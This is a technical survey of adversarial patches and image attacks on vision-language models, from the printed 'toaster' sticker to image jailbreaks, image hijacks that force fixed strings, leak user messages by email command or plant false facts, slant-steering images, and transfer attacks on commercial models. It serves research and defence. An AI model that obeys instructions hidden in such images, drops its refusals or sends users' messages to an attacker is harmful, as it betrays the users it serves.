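# From printed adversarial patches to image hijacks of vision-language models

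## What was the printed patch, and what changes when the model answers in text?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by optimisation so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong or does what the attacker wants. An adversarial patch is an adversarial example confined to one region of an image, so an attacker can print it and put it in front of a camera. The best-known patch is a sticker that a group at Google made in 2017. It caused image classifiers to report a toaster whatever else was in view. Since 2023, researchers have used the same kind of optimisation to attack vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and text and reply in text. A single image can undo a VLM's safety training or dictate its reply. The method is almost the same as the one behind the sticker, but the reason the Google group gave for the sticker's success applies only to classifiers.

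### Pixels, gradients and budgets

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually from 0 to 255, and outputs a probability for every label in a fixed set. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the output is, and its gradient gives the direction in which to change each internal weight to reduce the loss. The training program repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts in that direction. An attacker can use the same calculation but keep the weights fixed and change the pixels instead. The gradient then shows, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would move the output towards the attacker's goal.

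Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to one line:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the loss. Every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. The most that any pixel value may change, here ε, is called the perturbation budget. Researchers usually write it as a fraction of the 0 to 255 range, so 8/255 allows a shift of eight steps, about 3 per cent of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph, using a budget equal to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

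Their explanation for why such small changes are enough is mostly arithmetic. If a model adds up n inputs, with weights of average size m, then shifting each input by ε in the harmful direction moves the total by εmn. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so many invisible changes add up to a large change in the total. Random noise of the same size does little, because its positive and negative effects tend to cancel.

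Computing the gradient requires access to the model's weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has that access and black-box if not. Black-box attacks are harder but can still work because, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, models with different architectures and training data often misclassify the same adversarial example. An attacker can therefore optimise an example against a model whose weights they have, then try it on another model. If it works there too, the attack is said to transfer.

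The attacker still had to know the picture in advance and get the altered version to the model intact. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) removed much of the first requirement by finding a single faint pattern that misled a classifier on most natural images, but the attacker still had to add it to every pixel. Using a camera was also a problem, because ordinary adversarial examples tend to stop working when the viewpoint or lighting shifts. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) included these shifts in the optimisation. At each step, their method, Expectation over Transformation, draws random distortions, applies them to the current version of the object, and follows the gradient that improves the average result. A turtle that they 3D-printed with an optimised surface was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle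 in two. Tolerating a wider range of distortions generally required a larger perturbation.

### The toaster sticker

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, accepted that price and stopped trying to hide the change. They replaced one part of the image outright and let the pixels there take any value. The patch is the solution to

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{image } x,\ \text{location } l,\ \text{transformation } t}\,\Big[\log \Pr\big(c \mid A(x, p;\, t, l)\big)\Big]$$

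where p is the patch, c the label the attacker wants, and A the operation that scales and rotates the patch by t and pastes it over image x at location l. The symbol E stands for an average over random draws. In words, the program looks for the patch that makes "toaster" as probable as possible on average. The logarithm matters too, since it penalises near-total failures heavily and so discourages a patch that works brilliantly in some scenes and not at all in others.

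Averaging over images keeps the patch from depending on any particular background. This makes it universal, so the attacker need not know the scene. Averaging over locations lets the patch work anywhere in the frame. Averaging over transformations prepares it for changes in size and angle when it is printed and photographed, which are most of what it must withstand. Athalye and colleagues had also modelled colour errors and camera noise for their turtle, but Brown and colleagues did not optimise for print, and they advised readers who wanted to try the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

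Their demonstration used a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16, a standard classifier, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box result, because they had trained the patch jointly on VGG16 and four other classifiers, all built for the ImageNet photograph collection. For a black-box test, they trained a patch on four of the five and tried it on the fifth. They measured success at a range of patch sizes, pasting the patch at random places into 400 test images for each. The trained patches did far better than the control, an ordinary picture of a toaster, so showing the model a toaster does not by itself explain the effect.

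The held-out model was a fairly easy black-box test, though, because it shared a task and a label list with the four models used to produce the patch. Demitasse, a third-party phone app that the patch had not been designed for, was a harder test. The printed sticker fooled the app only when it filled a significant part of the picture. A patch meant to work on any picture generally had to be larger than a change made for one picture. Earlier work had misled a classifier on most of its test images by changing one pixel in a 32 by 32 picture, but in that work the attacker knew the picture and accepted any wrong label.

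The patch could also be disguised, though this weakened it somewhat. Brown and colleagues gave one version the outline of a peace sign and kept its colours close to a tie-dye pattern, and it retained much of its effect. They suggested that a person who noticed it might take it for art.

### Does a patch leave the rest of the scene alone?

Brown and colleagues argued that the patch works because it is more salient than any real object in the photograph. A photograph may contain several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so a classifier learns to find the most salient object. They therefore predicted that an object detector, which draws and labels a box around each thing it finds, would report a toaster where the sticker is and label everything else as before. They expected the same of segmentation models, which label an image region by region.

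In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted the original toaster patch into a scene and ran Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, which still recognised all the objects. They attributed this to the roughly 20,000 candidate regions that Faster R-CNN considers per image, since a patch trained to change one classification has little effect on so many.

DPatch then trained a new patch on the detector's own loss, which covers the boxes as well as the labels. A 20-by-20-pixel patch cut Faster R-CNN's mean average precision (mAP, a score out of 100 for finding the right objects in the right places) from 75.10 to 0.98. The effect depended heavily on the target label. Patches aimed at "cow" or "tv" brought the score close to zero, while one aimed at "boat" left it at 33.5.

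A real sticker would be less effective than those numbers suggest. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, pointed out that the DPATCH optimisation never clipped its pixels to the range of real colours, so no printer or screen could reproduce the result. When they repeated the method with clipping on YOLOv3, another detector, mAP fell only from 55.4 to 39.6. They argued that the DPATCH objective mainly rewards the detector for finding the patch, which it can do while still finding everything else. So they trained a patch to maximise the detector's error on the objects actually present. With valid colours, this patch lowered mAP from 55.4 to 13.8, or from 40.9 to 7.2 at the stricter confidence setting common in live use. Printed on ordinary paper and held up to a webcam, it made the detector miss objects that the patch did not touch. It worked less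 well on objects far from the patch and failed on those the detector identified with the most confidence.

However, mAP also falls when a detector reports many things that are not there, and *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022) attributes the success of both attacks to a salient patch producing such false detections. If so, Brown and colleagues' prediction might still hold for the real objects. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) separated false detections from the patch's effect on real objects. They put a patch covering less than 6% of the image in a corner, used only pictures in which it touched no object of the category under attack, and excluded false detections on the patch from the score. Average precision still fell from 76.85 to 56.24. The drop varied widely by category, with aeroplanes falling from 79 to 30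 and dining tables hardly at all. Blank and random-noise patches in the same place had no effect.

Saha and colleagues also found how the patch works. Fast detectors process the whole image in one pass, so their prediction for any object depends partly on its surroundings. When the researchers rebuilt the later layers to stop them combining neighbouring regions, the attack had no effect. But the rebuilt detector was about 17 points worse on clean images, which may explain why detectors aren't built that way.

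The prediction fits segmentation models better. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) reports work by Nesti and colleagues in which patches lowered these models' accuracy but did not easily corrupt them. For detectors, the prediction held for a patch trained to fool a classifier but not for patches in general. How much of the output an attacker can spoil depends a good deal on how much of it the patch's training objective covers.

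### From labels to sentences

Captioning systems, which describe a picture in a sentence, show the same pattern with text as the output. In the same month as the toaster sticker, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, made a whole caption the attacker's target. They observed that captions do not form a fixed list, and that treating each possible sentence as a class could produce more classes than there are training images. They therefore scored the target word by word. The probability of a sentence is the product of each word's probability given the words before it, so its logarithm is a sum that can be optimized with gradients. With faint changes spread over the whole image, they got the chosen caption 95.8% of the time. In one example, the system captioned a photograph of a stop sign as a brown teddy bear on a bed.

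Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *CAPatch*, tried the 2017 method directly on a captioning model. They trained patches to make the part of the model that processes images see a bus or a bird. The word "bus" appeared in 40.4% of the captions and "bird" in 32.1%, but words for the people in the picture disappeared only about 11% of the time. One caption described a horse eating a large bird in the grass. These results roughly fit the salience explanation, which predicts an extra object in an otherwise intact scene. They also trained a patch on the caption itself. When printed and worn on a jacket, it replaced the description with an unrelated one in 73.1% of trials while filling 5% of the image.

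A VLM extends the captioner's design. A vision encoder cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers summarising its content. A connector, or projector, converts these into vectors of the size that the language model uses for words. The language model then reads them in sequence with the user's text and produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In LLaVA, the early open model of *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connector was a single matrix. The layout is still typical, according to *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write it as

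$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [\,P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

with E the encoder, P the connector, f the language model, x the image, q the question and a the answer. They joined an encoder of about 400 million parameters to a language model of 743 billion and trained only the connector between them. The language model could use the pictures without any change to its own weights, even though the image vectors hardly resembled word vectors on arrival. The average of one kind stood almost at right angles to the average of the other. Typed text can only select vectors from a fixed table, while an image can supply vectors that match no word at all.

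For an attacker with the weights, every step in that formula is open to the gradient, from the reply back through the language model and the connector to the pixels. The objective is the one Chen and colleagues used for captions. Pick a target text with tokens y₁ to yₙ, and alter the image to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The attacker can average this sum over scenes, positions and distortions, just as the 2017 attack averaged the probability of "toaster". The attacker can also average over users' questions, so that one image works whatever the user types.

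The salience explanation does not apply to VLMs. Unlike a classifier, which must pick one label, a VLM can mention both the banana and the sticker. The attacker's target text also doesn't have to describe anything in the picture. It can be the start of an answer that the model's safety training would otherwise block, or a command for software that the model operates.

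## How can one image control what a vision-language model says?

An attacker who can follow the gradient from a VLM's reply back to the image's pixels still has to choose what reply to aim for. In 2023, two research groups chose differently. One optimised an image to make hateful sentences more likely and found that the image weakened the model's safety training in general. The other optimised images to produce a chosen response to whatever the user typed. Both groups had white-box access to small open models, so their success rates are now of historical interest, but later attacks still build on their objectives.

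### Sixty-six sentences

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. An image jailbreak is an image that makes such a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, made one from 66 derogatory sentences: 21 about a gender, 28 about a race and 17 about humanity as a whole. They got the sentences by prompting LLaMA-1, an early language model with no safety training. Calling the sentences y₁ to y₆₆, they looked for

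$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p(y_i \mid x)$$

where 𝓑 is the set of images the attacker will accept. In some runs that meant any image at all, and in others only images within a perturbation budget of a panda picture. They solved it with projected gradient descent, which moves the pixels a small step along the gradient, pulls back any that have left the allowed set, and repeats. The formula contains no user request, harmful or otherwise.

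After optimising the image, Qi and colleagues paired it with harmful instructions and gave both to MiniGPT-4, an open VLM built on the Vicuna language model. When they asked how to get away with murdering a spouse, MiniGPT-4 refused 70% of the time with the unaltered panda. With a panda altered by at most 16/255, it complied 78% of the time, although the optimisation had not targeted instructions for murder.

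For a broader test, they wrote 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten replies to each and judged the replies by hand. The table gives the share of replies that contained the harmful content. The last column gives the results of a text attack they ran for comparison.

| Type of request | Clean image | Altered image, no budget | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attacks | 26.2% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
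| Disinformation | 48.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

Identity attacks and hostility to humanity are close to the content of the 66 sentences, but the adversarial image also increased compliance with requests for disinformation and violence, which are not. However, MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of these requests when it saw a clean image, so its safety training was weak against them even without the attack.

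An automated test gave a similar result. It used the "challenging" subset of RealToxicityPrompts, 1,225 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. A toxicity classifier flagged 34.8% of MiniGPT-4's continuations with a clean image and 67.2% with the most effective altered one. A version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat is a better test of safety training, because Meta had trained LLaMA-2-Chat much more thoroughly to refuse. The flagged share for this version of LLaVA rose from 9.2% to 52.3% with an image optimised on it.

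Qi and colleagues took the idea from prompt tuning, which adapts a language model by optimising the input that comes before the user's text, without changing the model's weights. A small set of examples can be enough. Altering an image does technically the same thing, since the model reads the image as a run of vectors ahead of the question. On this account, the 66 sentences are examples of a "jailbroken mode", and the model generalises from them as it would from examples of any other task. If so, the effect should spread to new kinds of harm. When they tried 1,000 further hostile prompts, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 24.7% of the replies, up from 9.4%, and a few of those contained self-harm instructions, which the 66 sentences did not cover. All of this evidence comes from the model's outputs, and they did not examine its internal workings to see whether anything like a mode exists.

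In the version of their paper published in 2024, Qi and colleagues reported that OpenAI had cited their work in the safety documentation for GPT-4V, its first widely available VLM. They also reported that OpenAI had confirmed similar threats in private tests and added mitigations.

### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

An attacker can use the gradient to adjust a pixel in small steps, but text can only be changed one whole token at a time. The gradient may point towards a better vector that doesn't match any token in the vocabulary, so the attacker has to try substitutions and see which ones help. There are also far more possible images than short pieces of text. Qi and colleagues calculated that a 224-by-224-pixel picture, which MiniGPT-4 turns into 32 vectors, can take about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ different values. Thirty-two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10¹²⁸ combinations.

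To compare image and text attacks directly, they replaced the image with 32 optimised text tokens and kept the same objective. The text attack did worse on that objective than an image perturbation limited to 16/255, even though the text could be gibberish and the search used about 12 times as much computation. As the table shows, the text made some kinds of harmful reply more common, but the model complied with violent requests less often than it did with no attack. They noted that no theory guarantees the gap between image and text attacks and that better search methods might close it.

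In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested that possibility at about the same time. They tried to make the model begin its reply with a chosen toxic phrase, because a model that starts harmfully tends to continue that way. Two existing text attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, while altered images succeeded every time on all the VLMs they tried. The success criterion was lenient, since a reply counted if the toxic word appeared anywhere in it, even if the model swore at the user and then said it was joking.

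More usefully, Carlini and colleagues found that the text attacks often failed even when a working input existed, so their failures on Vicuna were poor evidence that Vicuna was robust. They used brute force on GPT-2, a small older model, to collect cases where they knew some input would produce the target. The better of the two text attacks solved 11.1% of these, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. They conjectured that a stronger text attack would break safety-trained models too, and Zou and colleagues published one the next month, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

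### Matching a behaviour, then a prompt

A jailbreak loosens a model's restrictions but leaves the user to choose the request. An image hijack makes a VLM carry out a behaviour that the attacker has chosen, whatever the user asks. The term comes from Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, which they first released in 2023. They defined a behaviour B as a rule that assigns a target response B(c) to every user message c. Their method, Behaviour Matching, searches for

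$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{c \in C} \mathcal{L}\big(M(x, c),\, B(c)\big)$$

where C is a large set of messages, M(x, c) stands for the VLM's predictions for each token of the target, given the tokens before it, and 𝓛 (the cross-entropy loss) measures how far those predictions are from the target. Unlike the objective of Qi and colleagues, this one includes the user's text, and with a large enough set the image also works on messages outside it.

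They used it for three attacks on LLaVA, again the version built on LLaMA-2-Chat:

- For the fixed string, every message gets the same sentence, which invites the user to download something from a malicious website. Success required an exact match.
- For the leaked context, the response is a command that would email the user's own message to the attacker. It had to be correctly formed and to contain the message.
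- For the jailbreak, a harmful request gets a reply that begins by agreeing to help. The researchers read the test replies and counted reasonable attempts to carry out the request.

The first two used a public set of 52,000 ordinary instructions for C, and the researchers tested the images on 1,000 others.

A fourth attack, planting a false fact, needed a different approach. Suppose the attacker wants LLaVA to answer as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. Writing thousands of sample conversations that reflect this would be laborious, while a one-line prompt saying so is easy. The obvious shortcut is to optimise an image until its vectors resemble those of the prompt. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tried this, and Bailey and colleagues confirmed informally that it does not work, because image vectors and word vectors sit too far apart. So they matched the effect of the prompt instead.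 In Prompt Matching the target behaviour is

$$B_p(c) = M(I,\; p + c)$$

which is the VLM's own output when it sees an ordinary image I and the attacker's prompt p in front of the user's message c.

The training target here is the full set of probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, because the prompt doesn't visibly change the answer to most messages. For example, LLaVA gives the same answer when asked for the capital of the United States, whether or not the prompt tells it about Rome. If the target were the written answer, nearly all the 52,000 instructions would be useless for training the image. The probabilities can shift even when the most likely word stays the same, so these instructions can still help train it.

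The table gives the success rates for all four attacks. The fractions are perturbation budgets.

| What the attacker changed | Fixed string | Leaked context | Jailbreak | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, no budget | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |
| Whole image, 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| Whole image, 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| Whole image, 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
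| Whole image, 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Text only (GCG) | 13.5% | 0% | 82% | not tested |

The first three attacks have a sharp threshold between 2/255 and 4/255. The false-fact attack needed far larger changes, and its success rate passed 80% only when there was no limit on how much the image could change. That figure comes from only 20 questions. Still, the image did more than make LLaVA repeat a sentence, since the model named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the Eiffel Tower.

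The jailbreak became less reliable when the researchers removed the budget. They attributed this to overfitting, saying that LLaVA learned to produce the agreeable opening but then stopped without giving any help.

GCG did well only on jailbreaks, where it scored 82%, higher than both the 4/255 image and the unrestricted one. It scored low on the fixed string partly because the test required an exact match, and most replies added extra tokens after the target sentence. On the leaked context, the attack itself fell short, because LLaVA often produced fragments of the email command but did not fill it in correctly. By 2023, text attacks could already jailbreak a model, but they were much worse at controlling its exact words.

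### How large does a patch have to be?

An attacker who controls one advert on a web page can change only part of what a VLM sees. Bailey and colleagues tested this case by digitally pasting square patches into 224-by-224-pixel images. They kept the same objective but changed only the pixels inside each patch, which could take any value.

When the square patch was always in the same place, a patch 60 pixels wide (7% of the image) made the model output the fixed string 95% of the time. An 80-pixel patch worked every time, and a 40-pixel patch (about 3% of the image) never worked.

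They then moved the patch to a random position at each step of training and again in testing, much as the toaster sticker's objective averaged over locations. A 120-pixel patch never worked, but a 160-pixel one, covering 51% of the image, succeeded 98% of the time. Random positions therefore required a patch with about seven times the area that a fixed position did. This was still easier than the sticker's task, because they randomised only the position and didn't print or photograph the patch.

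More precise control also required a larger patch. With a patch in a fixed position, the context-leaking attack worked only 4% of the time at 60 pixels and 92% at 100 pixels. With a moving patch, it never worked at 160 pixels and worked 36% of the time at 200, when the patch covered four-fifths of the picture.

Neither group showed a patch that jailbreaks a VLM. Qi and colleagues altered whole images. Bailey and colleagues ran no jailbreaks with patches, reasoning that the person jailbreaking a model is usually its user, who can supply the entire image.

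Unlike the other hijacks, whose changes had no obvious meaning, some of the moving patches contained legible words from the target sentence, such as "download" and "guide", and one had a downward arrow and what looked like the Windows logo. Bailey and colleagues suggested that a patch in a fixed place can exploit quirks in how the model processes that spot, while a moving patch has to rely on features that mean the same thing everywhere in the image. Reading the words is unlikely to fully explain how the patches controlled LLaVA, because *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaVA and two similar models could not recognise even plain black text on a white background.

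### Does cleaning the image stop the attack?

If an attack depends on exact pixel values, disturbing those values should weaken it. Qi and colleagues tried DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating diffusion model to reconstruct a clean version. For the image that had raised MiniGPT-4's flagged share to 67.2%, DiffPure lowered the share to between 29.9% and 39.3%, depending on the amount of noise, compared with 34.8% for a clean image. But in three of the 12 combinations of image and noise level, all with the smaller budgets of 16/255 and 32/255, the share stayed between 48% and 50%. Qi and colleagues also warned that an attacker who knew about DiffPure might optimise around it, and that it offers no protection when attackers run the model on their own computers.

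When Bailey and colleagues presented their work on an online forum, one commenter argued that heavy compression would make defence tractable, because chatbots rarely need fine detail and could answer most questions almost as well from a one-kilobyte picture as from a 500-kilobyte one. The commenter was willing to bet about $2,000 on a system that combined compression with several models. One reply cited an earlier defence that included JPEG compression, whose claimed 60% accuracy under attack fell to zero under a later attack. The researchers replied that compression might well stop the faint whole-image changes but possibly not the moving patches. They expected attackers to adapt in any case, and noted that LLaVA already took only small, low-resolution images.

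Their published tests support the point about moving patches. The researchers added random noise to fixed-string hijacks and, separately, compressed them as JPEGs at a range of quality settings. The moving patches still worked after heavy noise or compression, though they had not been trained for either. This may be because they contain legible shapes, which people can also still recognise after noise or compression.

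Zhang and colleagues later used the moving-patch technique in an attack that made MiniGPT-4's answers more positive in tone. The patch produced positive answers 54% of the time with no defence, 52% after JPEG compression and 25% after DiffPure, compared with 18% for a clean image. DiffPure rebuilds a picture with a learned model, which is close to the smarter compression the commenter had in mind, so the result gives the commenter some support. Zhang and colleagues call both the defences and the attacks in these tests preliminary.

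### Steering the tone of an answer

A fixed string is easy to notice, because someone who asks about a chart and gets an invitation to download a guide will suspect something is wrong. Zhang and colleagues wanted answers that a victim would accept, which respond to the question and fit the picture but still carry the attacker's slant. They call images that produce such answers self-interpreting images.

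The optimisation works as before, but with different target text. For each of 15 pictures, ChatGPT wrote 100 questions and then answered them with a particular slant. The image was optimised on 40% of these question-and-answer pairs, usually with each pixel value changed by at most 32/255 of its range, and tested on the rest. In one example, an optimised chart of a falling share price led LLaVA to describe the drop as a chance to buy cheaply.

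How well this worked depended on the slant and the model. The table compares the altered image with a typed instruction to answer with the same slant.

| Slant | Model | Clean image | Typed instruction | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | MiniGPT-4 | 18% | 61% | 44% |
| Negative | MiniGPT-4 | 16% | 16% | 33% |
| Negative | LLaVA | 3% | 25% | 5% |
| In Spanish | MiniGPT-4 | 0% | 79% | 80% |
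| In Spanish | LLaVA | 0% | 1% | 21% |
| Republican | MiniGPT-4 | 0% | 22% | 45% |
| Republican | LLaVA | 0% | 27% | 18% |
| Democratic | MiniGPT-4 | 0% | 15% | 38% |
| Democratic | LLaVA | 0% | 37% | 15% |

In several rows, the image did better than the instruction. Prompt Matching could not be expected to do this, because it copies the model's response to a prompt and is limited by how well that prompt works. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training LLaVA to describe pictures suppressed some of its underlying language model's abilities, and that the image recovers them by acting as a tuned prompt.

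ChatGPT, acting as judge, rated about 96% of the steered answers as relevant to both the question and the picture, but none of the answers produced by images made with Qi and colleagues' method. Relevance is a weaker standard than plausibility, though. When LLaVA was given an image designed to produce a Democratic slant and asked what the colour of a red apple represents, it answered that the colour stood for the redistribution of wealth. The study did not test whether people find such answers convincing. Making the change to the image harder to see weakened its effect. With the change limited to 16/255, MiniGPT-4 gave positive answers only 26% of the time.

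## Do these images work on models the attacker cannot inspect?

Commercial developers keep their models' weights private, so an attacker targeting a commercial product usually has to build an adversarial image on open models and hope that it transfers. Transfer depends mostly on what the image is meant to do. Image jailbreaks and image hijacks make a model follow an instruction hidden in the pixels, and they seldom work outside the models used to make them. Image-matching attacks only alter a picture so that the model describes it as if it were a different one. They succeed on commercial models in most trials by the usual measure, which is generous.

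### Jailbreaks that stay with their model

In early tests, images carrying hidden instructions transferred poorly to models they had not been optimised on. Bailey and colleagues optimised hijacks on two VLMs together and had a 0% success rate on a third. Qi and colleagues found that their images made other VLMs' output more toxic, but they did not show a full jailbreak on any of them. Both groups tried only a few models, though, and there were reasons to expect better transfer. Text strings that the GCG attack optimised on open language models had also jailbroken GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, and adversarial examples had transferred between image classifiers for years.

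Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), including Bailey, ran a much larger test in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, using more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they built themselves. Their objective was essentially the same as Behaviour Matching's, summed over all the attacked models, with helpful answers to harmful requests as the targets. They used Claude 3 Opus to rate how harmful and useful the replies were.

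Images optimised against a single model always jailbroke that model, in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not its language model had gone through safety training. They had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. The standard remedy is to attack several models at once, which should rule out images that exploit one model's quirks. In tests on three groups of eight models, each image jailbroke every model in its group, even on requests left out of the optimisation, but none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, which suggests that the extra models did little to narrow the search.

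They then tested how similar models must be for an image to transfer. Four of their VLMs had the same encoder, language model and random starting weights in the connector, and differed only in that three had extra training data. An image optimised on the model without the extra data raised the judge's score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original model. More training on the same data weakened the effect. After three passes through the data instead of one, the image raised the same model's score from about 30% to about 40%.

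Some developers train the connector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. An image optimised on a VLM trained jointly from the start did not transfer at all to an otherwise identical VLM whose connector was first trained alone. Attacking eight near-copies of a target together brought the score close to the maximum for every target except this one. Nobody outside the company is likely to have eight near-copies of a commercial model. The result may matter more for products built on open models, since an attacker can download the base model and train variants of it.

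Schaeffer and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that VLMs may process images and text in fundamentally different ways, and that further training changes a model's internal representations enough that the image stops working. The failure on the twin points to the connector, since the two models started from identical weights and differed in how training fitted image vectors to the language model. That could also explain why text transfers better. Language models learn the same words from much the same text, but each VLM learns its own mapping from pictures to vectors, and a jailbreak image may rely on vectors that work only with that mapping. The researchers stressed that they were not ruling out transferable image jailbreaks.

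### A jailbreak built like a sticker

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. Their method, UltraBreak, needs only one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B. Like the method behind the toaster sticker, it averages over random shifts, rotations and scalings, but it uses a blank background instead of varied scenes. It also penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

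They also loosened the target text. Earlier attacks, including Behaviour Matching, reward the exact tokens of a chosen reply, although many other replies would serve the attacker just as well. UltraBreak compares meanings, using the vectors that stand for tokens inside the language model. In outline, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(\mu_t,\ \textstyle\sum_{j\ge t} w_{t,j}\,e_j\big)\Big)$$

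where T is the length of the target. The vector μₜ is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the probability that the model gives each token at position t. The sum blends the vectors eⱼ of the target tokens still to come, with weights w that favour those closest in meaning to the model's prediction. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so an image does well if the reply is heading towards the gist of the target, whatever its exact words.

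Neither change achieves much alone. On Qwen2.5-VL, which was not used in the optimisation, the full method succeeded on 35.8% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. The success rate fell to 2.3% without the constraints on the image and to 2.9% without the looser target. The finished images contain shapes that resemble letters, as some of Bailey and colleagues' moving patches did. Cui and colleagues argue that these shapes transfer because VLMs of all kinds learn to read text in pictures.

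The table gives average success on models that the optimisation did not use. A language model judged whether each reply satisfied the harmful request.

| Test | Models | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Five open | 6.0% | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Five open | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| SafeBench | Five open | 40.6% | 71.1% |
| Mixed, without the most harmful requests | Three commercial | 20.0% | 32.3% |

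The commercial models were GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are small, cheap and now old. A 12-point gain on them is weak evidence about larger systems, especially since transfer generally declined as the target model grew.

The image is not the whole attack either. UltraBreak adds wording to each request that pushes the model towards complying, and Cui and colleagues measured what happens when the wording stays and the image goes. These are the AdvBench results for the four models in that comparison:

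| Model | No attack | Wording only | Wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA, nearly all of the effect comes from the wording, but on the other three models most of it comes from the image, so the image's effect does transfer to them. The comparison covers only open models, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point gain on commercial models comes from the image.

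FigStep, an older attack that uses no optimisation, did almost as well as UltraBreak. It writes the harmful request in the image as text, in the form of the start of a list for the model to complete. FigStep averaged 66.5% on SafeBench, against UltraBreak's 71.1%, and beat UltraBreak on two of the five models. But it needs a new image for every request, while UltraBreak uses the same image for all of them.

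### Making a model see another picture

An image-matching attack works further upstream. The attacker takes a source picture and a target picture, and alters the source until open vision encoders turn both into similar vectors:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \sum_{m} D\big(f_m(x_s+\delta),\ f_m(x_t)\big)$$

Here x_s is the source image, x_t is the target image, δ is the change to the pixels, f_m is one of the encoders, and D is a measure of distance between vectors. The encoders are mostly versions of CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions. The objective does not include any reply text, so the attacker does not need to know how the target system connects its encoder to its language model.

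In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report testing such an attack on five commercial models in August 2026. MLLM, short for multimodal large language model, is another name for a VLM. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of pictures per model and a budget of 16/255, and asked each model for a short description. The table compares their method with MPCAttack, which was on average the stronger of two earlier attacks they ran on the same pairs.

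| Model | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% |

Their method matches local details of the two pictures as well as the overall vectors, and it optimises over changes in brightness and colour, much as Athalye and colleagues did for their turtle. Removing the brightness and colour changes lowered the success rate by 18 points in a smaller test on six older commercial models. Newer models were not consistently safer. The attack worked less often on Claude Opus 5 than on Claude Opus 4.8 (82.2%), but more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%). None of these studies tested models newer than the five in the table.

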